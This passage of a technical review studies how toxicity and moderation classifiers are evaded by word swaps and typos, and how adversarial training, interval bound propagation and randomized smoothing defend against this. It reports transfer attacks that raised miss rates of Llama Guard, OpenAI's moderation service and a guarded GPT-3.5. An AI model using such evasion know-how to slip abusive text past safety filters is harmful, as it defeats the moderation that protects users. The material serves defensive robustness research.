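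The Wikipedia classifiers improved much less. Training them on ToxicTrap's rewordings reduced the attack's success rate on flagged comments from 99% to 60% for the one-verdict classifier and from 99% to 72% for the one with several labels. The attacks also needed about twice as many queries and changed nearly twice as many words.

Training on one attack barely reduced ordinary performance. Training on five lowered the tweet classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.730 to 0.685. Its average recall, the mean share of each class that it recognised, fell from 0.710 to 0.641. Attack success rates do not reflect this decline because they exclude toxic tweets that the classifier misses without any rewording.

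Adversarial training can also increase false flags. When Zhu and colleagues trained detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on their altered toxic comments, its miss rate on such comments fell from 54% to 23%. But its false-flag rate on harmless comments altered to look toxic rose from 1.6% to 23%, probably because the classifier had learned to treat odd wording as a sign of abuse. Adding altered harmless comments to the training data, in balanced numbers, lowered the false-flag rate to 4% and kept the miss rate at 23%. Adversarial training for moderation should therefore include both kinds of altered comments.

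Results are less predictable in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, which compares two defences on Jigsaw's comments. The first shifts word embeddings in a damaging direction during training. A BERT classifier trained this way correctly classified 42.7% of attacked texts after its third pass through the data, but only 10.9% after its fourth. Its accuracy on unaltered text barely changed, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed the drop.

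The second defence added attacked texts to the training data. For a classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, this raised accuracy on attacked texts from zero to 59.1% but lowered accuracy on unattacked comments from 94.5% to 83.6%. Only about 8% of the unattacked comments were toxic, so even if the classifier missed all of them, it must also have flagged harmless comments making up at least another 8% of the test set. On machine-written hate speech, the same defence did not lower accuracy on unattacked texts.

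Hauser and colleagues found that a simple form of adversarial training did not help on Yelp reviews, where TextFooler's success rate rose from 90% to 95%. Random swaps, chosen without running an attack, worked better there and took far less computing time.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because it lowers the loss only on the rewordings that an attack happened to find. The 6% on tweets is also a lower limit on the classifier's vulnerability, because Bespalov and colleagues attacked the retrained classifiers only with greedy searches. On the original classifier, beam search had found many evasions that greedy search missed. Kurita and colleagues add that the defender would need to know which words the attacker will use, and attackers can change their word lists at any time. Certified training does not depend on a particular search, because it trains against a calculated limit on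 the worst case, but it still depends on the word list.

### Tests on newer moderation models

An attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the target classifier. Zhu and colleagues took rewordings that had fooled their own small classifiers, filtered out most of the bad ones, and sent the rest unchanged to other moderation systems. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier built on a language model, missed 77% of the altered Wikipedia comments, compared with 44% of unaltered toxic ones. Detoxify's miss rate rose from 9% to 36%.

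OpenAI's moderation service missed 24.1% of the unaltered Wikipedia comments and 21.7% of the altered ones, but its miss rate on tweets rose from 25% to 36%. The two groups of Wikipedia comments are not matched, because the altered ones all came from comments that the small classifiers had flagged. Those comments were probably easier to recognise even before the rewording, so the comparison may understate the harm it caused.

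GPT-3.5, running under Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software, had the lowest miss rate, at 9% on Wikipedia comments and 7% on tweets. But it also flagged 60% of the harmless Wikipedia comments that Zhu and colleagues had altered to look toxic. A system that flags so much harmless text will also catch most reworded abuse, so its low miss rate is poor evidence of robustness.

None of these systems is newer than 2024, and recent tests are few. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* reports that word swaps chosen using the model's weights had an 80.5% success rate against Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter model, on machine-written statements about minority groups. That figure probably includes some harmless statements flipped to toxic, so it is not purely an evasion rate. Rewordings made for BERT or RoBERTa succeeded against Llama Guard 2 at most 15% of the time, but this offers limited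 protection because anyone can download the model and attack it directly.

OpenAI has since replaced the moderation model that Zhu and colleagues tested. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) found the new model only slightly more robust to adversarial hate campaigns.

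## Interval bounds, a proof over every combination of listed synonyms

Certified training needs a limit on how far any allowed rewording can push the score, which no attack search can supply. Interval bound propagation calculates this limit by working through the network from the first layer to the final score. Along the way, it gives every number a lower and an upper limit that together enclose all the values the number could take across the perturbation set. In 2019, Jia and colleagues at Stanford and a group at DeepMind adapted the technique from images to text.

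### The lists of substitutes

Jia and colleagues list up to eight neighbours per word, basing their lists on those of an existing attack program, which also sets a maximum distance for each neighbour. They filter the lists with a language model, which scores each swap using the six words on either side. They reject a swap if it makes the passage more than about 150 times less likely, which is a drop of more than 5 in log probability.

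The language model tests each swap with the rest of the original sentence unchanged, so a combination of accepted swaps can still read badly. In one of the paper's examples, the reviewer's error "how the did it" became "how the am it". In another, "toughest" replaced "worst". A certificate has to cover these versions too, although no careful writer would use them.

Nearly half of the words in the vocabulary, 24,389 out of 50,000, have no listed neighbours. The certificate holds only if an attacker leaves those words alone. For the film reviews, Jia and colleagues also deleted every word outside the vocabulary before classification, so that the network could not be certified by relying on words the attacker was not allowed to change. This is sensible in an experiment on film reviews, but a moderation system that did the same would delete a misspelt or newly coined insult and then certify its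 verdict on the rest of the comment.

### The box around a word

The classifier represents each word w by an embedding φ(w), and φ(w)ⱼ is the j-th number in it. For the word at position i, the method finds the smallest and largest value of each number over the whole synonym set:

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(wᵢ).

These limits define the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the embeddings of all the permitted words.

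In a small example, the comment is the single word "idiot", its substitutes are "fool" and "moron", and each word's embedding has two numbers. The classifier scores a word by subtracting the second number and 0.7 from the first, and it flags any word that scores above 0.

| Word | First number | Second number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| fool | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| moron | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

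The lowest real score is 0.2, so the classifier flags all three words and no listed swap evades it. The box runs from 1.5 to 2.0 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.9 in the second. Its worst corner is (1.5, 0.9), where the score is 1.5 − 0.9 − 0.7 = −0.1, which is below the threshold, so the proof fails.

No word is at that corner, which combines the first number of "fool" with the second number of "moron". The box contains it only because the limits on each number are set separately. This makes the method sound but incomplete.

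### From the box to the score

A longer comment has one box for each word position. For 20 words with nine choices each, the method looks up 180 embeddings to build the boxes. After that it computes only with limits, so it never lists the 9²⁰ combinations. Each type of calculation in the network has its own rule for turning limits on its inputs into limits on its output.

A linear layer multiplies its inputs z by weights a and adds a constant b. The largest output comes from pairing positive weights with upper limits and negative weights with lower limits. Jia and colleagues write this as a midpoint μ and a half-width r:

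μ = a · (ℓ + u)/2 + b, r = |a| · (u − ℓ)/2, and the output lies between μ − r and μ + r.

In the example, the midpoint of the box is (1.75, 0.55), which gives μ = 0.5. The half-widths are 0.25 and 0.35, so r = 0.6 and the score lies between −0.1 and 1.1.

Many networks apply a function that never decreases, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying the function to each limit gives the new limits.

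Some networks also multiply two uncertain numbers. The product reaches its smallest and largest values when each number is at one of its limits, so four multiplications are enough to find its range. If one number lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product lies between −4 and 8.

Attention, the mechanism that lets a network relate words to one another, also needs a rule for softmax. Softmax turns a list of scores z₁, …, z_m into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight on word c is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits:

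u_c′ = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ_{j≠c} exp(ℓⱼ)).

Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the smallest possible weight. The rules for products and softmax were new in this paper. They extended the method to networks with attention and to LSTMs, which read a text word by word and keep a running memory.

The last step checks the limits on the final score. For a toxic comment, the certificate holds if the lower limit is above the threshold. With several classes, it holds if the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limits for all the others.

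### Training a network that the method can verify

If a developer trains a network in the ordinary way, the limits usually end up too far apart to prove anything. Certified training therefore includes the calculated worst case in the quantity that training minimises. Jia and colleagues use, summed over the training examples,

(1 − κ) · loss(x, y) + κ · worst(x, y).

Here loss(x, y) is the ordinary loss on text x with correct label y, and worst(x, y) is the upper limit on the loss over the perturbation set. The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between these two terms. It rose to 0.8 for film reviews and 0.5 for the paper's other task.

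For the comment "idiot", a common loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), so the ordinary loss at a score of 0.8 is 0.37. Adversarial training adds the loss on the worst real swap, "moron", which is 0.60. Certified training instead uses the loss at the empty corner, which is 0.74. With κ = 0.8 the total is 0.67, and training can lower it by raising the scores of all three words or by shrinking the box.

One way to shrink the box is to change the embeddings. Jia and colleagues put a small trainable layer between the fixed embeddings and the box, so that training could move the words' embeddings. Suppose this layer computed the first number minus the second for each word. The three results would be 1.5, 1.3 and 0.9, so the limits would be 0.9 and 1.5, and the lowest score would be 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. That is the true minimum, and the proof would succeed. Drawing the box before subtracting gives −0.1 again.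 In practice, the best network for film reviews reached more than 70% certified accuracy on development data with the box drawn after the layer, but no more than 52.2% with the box drawn before it or without the layer.

Training also has to start with small boxes. Jia and colleagues shrank each box towards the original word at first and expanded it to full size over many passes through the data. Using full-size boxes from the start reduced certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6% for one type of network and from 68.8% to 46.6% for another. Each pass took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

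### Accuracy under attack and under proof

The experiments used two tasks. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the network decides whether a review is positive or negative. On SNLI, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change any word in a review, but only words in the second sentence of an SNLI pair.

The table gives accuracy under a simulated attack, followed by certified accuracy. The attack keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them. The convolutional network examines short runs of neighbouring words, and the bag-of-words network combines the embeddings, ignoring word order.

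| Training | IMDB, convolutional | SNLI, bag of words | SNLI, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% / 0.1% | 40.5% / 2.3% | 40.3% / 1.4% |
| With randomly swapped words added | 35.2% / 0.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 70.8% / 1.4% |
| Certified | 75.0% / 74.2% | 75.0% / 72.7% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

Training on random synonym swaps did nearly as well as certified training on the short SNLI sentences. It did far worse on reviews, where the median text has 10³¹ versions and random swaps cover almost none of them. Even on SNLI, it produced very few proofs of robustness.

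Certified training changed the kind of error that remained. The attack sometimes needed only a couple of swaps to fool an ordinary network and sometimes needed 15 or more. Against the certified network, it either succeeded after a couple of swaps or failed. The certified network's remaining errors were mostly on reviews it was already unsure about. Before the attack, it had given the correct answer more than 70% confidence in only 14% of these errors, compared with 92% of the ordinary network's errors.

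Training with interval bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered text, from 89% to 81% on IMDB reviews and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The certified IMDB network reached only 86% on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might recover some of the loss. A platform that trained a toxicity classifier this way would want to know how many of the extra mistakes were missed abuse, how many were false flags, and which users they affected.

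Neither task is toxicity detection, so the figures may not carry over. The opinion in a film review is spread over many words, so a loose bound on one word may matter little. The classification of a short insult can depend on a single word, and a loose bound on that word is enough to make the proof fail. But short comments also have fewer words to swap, which may make the proof easier.

### A limit on the number of changes

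*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) considers attackers who can change only a few words or characters. Boxes suit this case badly because they allow every word to change at once. The paper instead uses a simplex, a shape whose corners are the original text and every version with exactly one change. The method passes each corner through the first layer, takes the smallest and largest results, and uses ordinary intervals for the remaining layers.

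In the "idiot" example, the corners are the three words themselves. A linear score over such a shape is always lowest at a corner, so the lower limit is 0.2 and the proof succeeds, although the box failed on the same words and classifier.

To allow up to δ changes, Huang and colleagues stretch the shape away from the original text by a factor of δ. Suppose one swap moves the text's embedding by d₁ and another, at a different position, moves it by d₂. With δ = 2, the text with both swaps is the midpoint of two stretched corners:

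x + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x + 2d₁) + ½(x + 2d₂).

The stretched shape therefore contains every allowed combination and has no more corners than before. But the stretched corners no longer correspond to real texts, so the limits become looser as δ grows.

The experiments used sentences from film reviews and short news articles. Synonyms came from a database of paraphrases and had to be the same part of speech. Typos replaced a character with one next to it on the keyboard. With at most three changes, a film review sentence had up to 5,136 versions with synonyms and 1,436,026 with typos. These were few enough to check exhaustively, so Huang and colleagues could measure the true worst-case accuracy instead of only bounding it. For news articles, they allowed at most two typos.

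| Texts and changes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, typos | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |
| Film sentences, synonyms | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |
| News, typos | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

Each entry gives the percentage of texts classified correctly without changes, under a simulated attack, and under every allowed version.

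Attack tests can overstate a network's robustness to typos. A network adversarially trained on typos kept 74.9% accuracy against the simulated attack, slightly more than the certified network, but the full check found that only 25.8% of sentences were safe. One typo that the attack missed turned "seen" into "sern" and changed the classification of a bored review from negative to positive.

The case for certified training is much weaker with synonyms. The perturbation sets were small, and adversarial training came within two points of certified training in worst-case accuracy while scoring 3.3 points higher in ordinary accuracy. Certified training helps most when the attacker has too many options for a search to cover.

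The typo proofs would not have covered the 2017 attack on Perspective. Doubling a letter or adding a full stop makes the text longer, and the proofs cover only replacements of one character by another.

Huang and colleagues also repeated the synonym experiments with embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. This made the simplex smaller, and the number of sentences the method could verify rose by up to 33.2%, even for a network with ordinary training, though ordinary accuracy fell slightly.

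### Why the limits become useless in deep transformers

Both groups used shallow networks. Huang and colleagues warn that the bounds are "likely to become looser" with more layers, and they left self-attention, which transformers use, to future work. Jia and colleagues saw a similar problem in LSTMs, where the bounds pass through one step for every word. Their best certified accuracy on film reviews was 63.0% for an LSTM and 74.2% for the convolutional network.

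The cause is the same as for the empty corner in the "idiot" example. Intervals do not capture how two numbers depend on each other, and the resulting error can grow at every layer. Suppose a and b each lie between 0 and 1. One layer computes p = a + b and q = a − b, and the next recovers the original values as a = (p + q)/2 and b = (p − q)/2. But the limits on p are 0 and 2, and those on q are −1 and 1, so the recovered a appears to lie between −0.5 and 1.5, an interval twice as wide as the original. Twelve such pairs of layers would match the 24-layer depth of Perspective's 2022 transformer and multiply the width by 4,096.

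In this simple case, merging the layers would avoid the problem. Real networks apply nonlinear functions between layers, so their layers can't be merged. Their weights differ from the example's, so the widths may not double as they do here, but information is lost in the same way.

When the intervals are already wide, attention widens them further. Suppose a comment has 20 words and each attention score lies between −5 and 5. The softmax rule then gives each word's weight an upper limit of 99.9%. The real weights add up to 100%, so at most one word can come near that limit, but the next calculation still has to allow for every word reaching it at once. That calculation multiplies the weights by other uncertain numbers, which widens the intervals again.

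When the computed bounds allow almost any final score, the lower bound falls below any useful threshold and the method certifies nothing. Attention alone does not necessarily make the method fail, as the attention network's 72.4% on SNLI shows, but that network had far fewer layers than a modern moderation model.

Certified training can keep the intervals narrow by restricting the weights, but it lowered accuracy by several points even in shallow networks. The need for this training also means that a platform can't compute useful certificates for its existing classifier. Zonotopes, shapes that track some of the dependencies between numbers, give tighter bounds than intervals.

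### Limits on how fast the output can change

Newer work approaches the problem through the network's sensitivity. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a growth bound matrix M. Each entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on the size of the derivative of output Fᵢ with respect to input number j, at every possible input. A derivative measures how fast the output changes as the input does, so for any altered input x′,

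|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|.

In the "idiot" example, the score changes by 1 for each unit of change in either number, so both entries of M are 1. Replacing "idiot" with "moron" changes the numbers by 0.2 and 0.4, so the score can fall by at most 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2, which is its real score. Replacing it with "fool" changes them by 0.5 and 0.3, which gives a lower limit of 0.0. The real score is 0.6 because the two changes partly cancel, but the formula ignores their signs. This proof also fails, though narrowly, because 0.0 is not above the threshold.

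Training minimises (1 − β) · loss + β · ΣMᵢⱼ, where β sets how strongly it penalises sensitivity. The penalty doesn't use a synonym list, which partly addresses the complaint that defenders rarely know which words an attacker will choose. A certificate would still need to limit how far x′ can be from x, and therefore which words are permitted.

Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a network that updates its memory of the text by fixed linear rules. They tested the method on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, where the network sorts questions into ten topics. On IMDB, the convolutional network had an ordinary accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 81.7% for interval training. Its accuracy under attack was higher than with interval training by less than a point for two of the attacks and by 8.4 points for the third. Training a bidirectional LSTM took 25 seconds per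 pass through the data instead of nearly five minutes. S4 gained less protection. Its accuracy on IMDB was 88.1% with ordinary training, and between 42.6% and 52.6% under attack with the penalty.

These results are good, but they are not certified accuracies. The paper calls 84.3% on IMDB "certified robust accuracy", but that is the accuracy left after one particular search attack. It does not report the share of texts for which the bound proves the verdict. For the LSTM, the matrix covers only the last step in each reading direction, so it does not limit how a swap near the middle of a review affects the memory that reaches that step.

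The follow-up from June 2026, S-GBT, adds a penalty on second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. Bouri and colleagues use Tᵢⱼₖ for the limit on the second derivative of output i with respect to inputs j and k. Their bound is

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|, where δ = x′ − x.

For a fixed network, this method cannot prove more than the 2025 bound. The first sum is already a valid limit because M holds at every input, and the second sum can only add to it. A tighter version would replace M with the actual derivatives at x. As the method stands, any benefit has to come from the penalty's effect on training.

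Bouri and colleagues tested convolutional networks and bidirectional LSTMs on the same two datasets. They report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 points above the earlier method's 67.3%. The 90.7% is also accuracy under a search attack, and it counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The convolutional network classified 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, so it classified about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The earlier method's figure appears to count all texts, in which case the new method did worse.

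The next table applies this correction to every network. Each pair gives ordinary accuracy, then the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks. The last column multiplies the two 2026 figures to estimate the share of all texts.

| Network and data | Interval training | Growth bounds, 2025 | S-GBT, 2026, as reported | S-GBT, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 81.7% / 75.9% | 90.2% / 76.3% | 79.4% / 80.3% | 63.8% |
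| LSTM, IMDB | 77.6% / 67.5% | 89.6% / 76.8% | 88.4% / 85.6% | 75.7% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | 63.1% / 54.8% | 72.8% / 66.1% | 63.3% / 88.6% | 56.1% |
| LSTM, Yahoo! | 54.3% / 47.0% | 73.0% / 67.0% | 66.4% / 87.5% | 58.1% |

By this estimate, the second-order penalty does worse than the 2025 method in all four rows, and worse than interval training for the convolutional network on IMDB. The estimate assumes that the attacked samples were typical of the test sets, but the gaps on Yahoo! Answers are large, at about nine or ten points.

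Neither growth-bound paper derives a limit for a transformer layer. Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy for a BERT-based classifier under TextFooler on 500 film reviews, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT, but they kept BERT's 12 layers fixed as a source of embeddings and trained a smaller network on top. Swapping one word also changes the embeddings BERT produces for the surrounding words, and the growth bounds do not limit the size of those changes.

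## Randomized smoothing, a guarantee from votes over altered copies

Randomized smoothing uses only the classifier's outputs, whereas interval bounds must be calculated through every layer of the network. It makes many randomly altered copies of a comment, classifies each one and returns the majority label. The proof depends on how many of those copies a rewording can affect, so it works for networks of any size or design. Researchers developed the technique for images, and Ye and colleagues were among the first to apply it to text, in SAFER.

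### Why the vote moves slowly

Let p(x) be the share of all possible altered copies of a comment x that the ordinary classifier f labels as toxic. The smoothed classifier g flags x when p(x) is above 0.5.

Suppose every copy hides most of the comment's words, and an author changes one word. A copy that hides the changed word looks the same whether it came from the original or the reworded comment, so f gives it the same verdict. Only the copies that show the changed word can vote differently. If they make up a fraction Δ of all copies, then

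p(x′) ≥ p(x) − Δ.

So g flags every such x′ if p(x) − Δ > 0.5. This is the one-sided guarantee that moderation needs, and it holds for any f that always gives the same output for the same text.

The guarantee applies only to g, so the platform has to moderate by vote, and f has to classify altered text well. Developers therefore usually train f on altered copies.

Masking gives the simplest formula for Δ. Take a comment of h words. Each copy keeps k of them, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a blank marker. There are C(h, k) ways to choose the kept words, all equally likely. If the author has changed d words, C(h − d, k) of those choices avoid all the changed words. The rest show at least one, so

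Δ(d) = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k).

For example, suppose a comment has 20 words, each copy keeps 4, and f calls 75% of the copies toxic. There are 4,845 possible copies, and 3,876 of them hide any given word, so changing one word can affect at most 20% of the copies. At least 55% would still be called toxic, which is still a majority, so the proof succeeds. Only 3,060 copies hide both of two given words, so changing two words can affect up to 37%. That could leave only 38% called toxic, so the proof fails for two words and the certified radius is one word.

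The failure at two words doesn't mean that an evasion exists, because the bound assumes that every affected vote turns harmless.

Keeping fewer words in each copy makes each change matter less. The table shows the share of toxic votes that a 20-word comment must exceed and the largest radius that a unanimous vote could certify.

| Words kept | Share needed for radius 1 | Share needed for radius 2 | Largest possible radius |
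|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | impossible | 1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 9 |

A classifier given only one or two words of a comment has little information, so it may never reach these shares. Every smoothing method involves some version of this trade-off.

### Random synonyms from a list

SAFER alters each copy by swapping words instead of hiding them. It uses the familiar perturbation set in which every word may be replaced with a listed synonym.

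To make the random copies, Ye and colleagues build a second, longer list for each word. They follow chains of synonyms (synonyms of synonyms, and so on) and keep up to 100 of the linked words closest to the original. Each copy replaces every word with a random choice from its longer list, which includes the word itself.

The proof depends on how much these longer lists overlap. If "idiot" and "fool" share 95 of the 100 words on their lists, swapping one for the other leaves 95% of the random choices unchanged. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the list of word i and the list of any of its synonyms. When every word may change, the vote can shift by at most

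1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L.

With 20 words and an overlap of 99% at each position, the limit is 0.18, so a toxic share above 0.68 is enough for the proof. With an overlap of 95%, the limit rises to 0.64 and the proof fails regardless of the vote. If a chain contains fewer than 100 words, all its members share one list, so the overlap is 100% and swaps within the chain cannot change the vote.

On IMDB film reviews, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 81.2% with a convolutional network, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for the two interval methods on the same lists. It reached 87.4% with BERT, which the interval methods could not handle. On Amazon reviews, SAFER's certified accuracy was only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% and 12.4% for the interval methods.

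Increasing the length of the longer list greatly reduced the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews. With 20 words per list, it classified 88.5% of them correctly but had a certified accuracy of only 65.6%. With 1,000 words, its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.5%, while its certified accuracy was 65.1%. The copies were then so scrambled that rewording a review hardly changed the verdicts, but many of the verdicts were wrong.

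SAFER's guarantee does not cover words outside its lists. Ye and colleagues suggest adding an unknown-word token to every list, a fix they call naive.

### Random masking, with no list

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that a defender can't know which synonyms an attacker will use. Their method, RanMASK, uses the masking described above. Its perturbation set contains every text of the same length that differs from the original in at most d words, whatever the new words are.

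A misspelt word counts as one changed word, so a radius of one would cover the doubled letter that fooled Perspective in 2017. The interval proofs for typos did not cover that change. A radius of one would not cover a space inserted into an insult, because the space adds a word to the comment.

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK with RoBERTa. On AG-News, a set of short news items sorted by topic, they report a median radius of five words and 91.1% accuracy at 90% masking. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, they report a median radius of two words at 80% masking, with accuracy of 81.4%, down from 92.4% with light masking.

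These radii are probably too high. The certification procedure printed in the paper raises the number of changed words until the test fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed, which is one lower. The SST2 results point to the same mistake. At 20% masking, a changed word appears in about 80% of the copies, so the bound can guarantee at most about 0.2 of the vote. That is too little to certify even one changed word, yet the paper reports a median radius of one. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, later ran RanMASK on AG-News at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95% and got median radii of 2, 4 and 4, where the original paper has 3, 5 and 5.

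RanMASK also uses a tighter bound than the one derived above, with βΔ in place of Δ, where β is the toxic share among the copies that show a changed word. The formula is correct, because a copy already classified as harmless has no toxic vote to lose. But β depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues find that β is close to the overall share p(x) and use p(x) instead, but they estimate β by averaging over randomly chosen positions, and an attacker doesn't choose positions at random.

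Suppose the classifier labels 80% of the copies of the 20-word comment toxic. With β set to 0.80, the method calculates that changing two words can shift at most 0.29 of the vote. That leaves 0.505, so it certifies the comment against two word changes. But suppose every copy showing either of two insults is labeled toxic. β is then 1 for those two positions, and replacing both insults with harmless words could lower the toxic share to 0.43, so the certified comment would go unflagged. Setting β to 1 throughout, as in the worked example, avoids this error but gives smaller radii.

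RanMASK helped against simulated attacks, raising accuracy on AG-News under the TextFooler attack from 15.8% to 55.1%. Part of that gain comes from the attacker getting less information, since a vote count that barely changes gives a greedy search little to guide it. When the method averaged the classifier's raw scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under the same attack was 42.7%.

### Random deletion, for insertions and deletions too

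CERT-ED, from a group at the University of Melbourne, deletes words instead of masking them. It deletes each word from a copy independently, with a fixed probability p_del. If someone inserts a word into a comment, most copies will drop it, and those copies could also have come from the original comment. Deletion can therefore protect against changes in length, even though it never adds words to the copies.

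The perturbation set contains every text within r edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word. Huang and colleagues prove that the worst case is r replacements. All r replaced words vanish together from a share p_del^r of the copies, and the remaining copies might all switch to the runner-up. If μ₁ is a lower limit on the winner's vote share and μ₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's, the verdict is safe as long as

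μ₁ − (1 − p_del^r) > μ₂ + (1 − p_del^r).

Solving for r gives the certified radius, log((2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2) / log(p_del), rounded down. With a deletion rate of 90% and a vote of 0.95 to 0.05, the radius is five edits. With a rate of 80% and a vote of 0.75 to 0.25, the radius is one edit. This is the same radius as in the masking example, but it also covers adding or removing a word.

The table gives the results for RoBERTa at a deletion rate of 90%.

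| Task | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 |

None of these tasks is toxicity detection. Spam and unreliable news are the closest to it because the people who write them want to get past a filter, and Huang and colleagues chose them for that reason. Raising the deletion rate on spam to 95% increased the median radius to 10 with no loss of accuracy.

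In another respect, film reviews are the better comparison, because abuse is often as concentrated as sentiment. Huang and colleagues note that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, whereas signs of fake news are spread through the text. Comments are usually much shorter than these reviews, however. The median IMDB certificate covers two edits in a text of about 231 words, which is less than 1%, while ToxicTrap may change 10% of the words.

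Counting edits by word also means that some readable disguises take many edits. Adding one friendly word, as in the 2018 attack on Perspective, is one edit. Removing all the spaces from a 20-word comment is 20 edits (19 deletions and one substitution), though a reader can still understand the comment.

*AdaptDel*, a follow-up by Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. A long article can still be recognisable after losing 95% of its words, but a short text may not be. Varying the rate complicates the proof, because an inserted word changes the text's length and therefore the chance of deletion for each of the other words. The paper derives a new bound that allows for this.

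The mean certified radius rose by more than 50% on average across four datasets. On Yelp reviews, which the classifier sorts into five star ratings, the radius rose from 0.75 edits with CERT-ED to 0.99. Accuracy there was 57.0%, compared with 58.6% for CERT-ED and 69.3% without smoothing. The basic version would help little with comments, because it keeps the old fixed rate for texts of below-average length.

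The paper's headline claim is that it increases the number of texts a typical certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That number grows by about seven orders of magnitude with each extra edit, because any of some 50,000 vocabulary entries can fill each changed position. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude therefore corresponds to about four more edits. Nearly all the additional texts are gibberish, so the radius is a better measure for moderation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

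Two other methods apply smoothing to the numbers that represent a text. One of them, Text-CRS (2024), has certificates for word swaps, insertions, deletions and reordering. The CERT-ED paper finds that, for texts of more than two words, the Text-CRS insertion and deletion certificates cannot guarantee robustness to even one insertion or deletion. For example, deleting the first word of a 20-word comment moves the other 19 words one place each and sends an empty slot 19 places to the end. Text-CRS counts this as a total movement of 38, but the most it can certify for that length is 20. The analysis comes from a competing group and assumes the worst position for a deletion, which a certificate has to cover.

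CISS, a 2022 method based on causal intervention, adds random noise to the network's internal representation of a text. Its radius is a distance between representations, so covering a rewording also requires a limit on how far the permitted swaps can move the representation.

### When the abuse lies in one word

A 20-word comment might be polite apart from one "idiot". If each copy keeps four words, only 20% of the copies contain the insult, and the other 80% look harmless. The smoothed classifier therefore doesn't flag the comment, and there is no toxic verdict to certify.

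Zeng and colleagues describe the same problem for a review whose only positive word is "love". Once masking hides more than half the words, most copies no longer contain that word. On SST2, accuracy fell to 49.6% at 90% masking, and they could not train a working classifier at that rate.

Masking fewer words still gives no certificate. If each copy keeps 11 of the 20 words, the insult appears in 55% of the copies, so g can flag the comment. But changing one word can now shift 55% of the votes, which is the entire toxic share.

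Lowering the voting threshold doesn't help either. A platform could flag any comment with a toxic share above, say, 0.15. Let b be the share of toxic verdicts among copies that hide the insult. With four words kept, and assuming that f recognises the insult whenever it sees it,

p(x) = 0.20 + 0.80b, and p(x) − Δ(1) = 0.80b.

By changing the insult, an author can affect the votes on exactly those copies that show it. The certificate has to rest on the remaining copies, so it exists only if f labels the comment toxic because of the words around the insult. A classifier trained on masked comments might learn to do this, for instance by treating "you are such a" followed by a blank as abusive, but it would then also tend to flag compliments.

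Comments with several insults are easier to certify. If a comment contains two, at least one appears in 37% of the altered copies. Changing one word can lower the toxic share by at most 20 percentage points, which leaves a guaranteed share of 17%. At a threshold of 15%, the comment would stay flagged after any one-word change. The platform would need to check how many harmless comments also reach that threshold.

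### One word from an insult to a compliment

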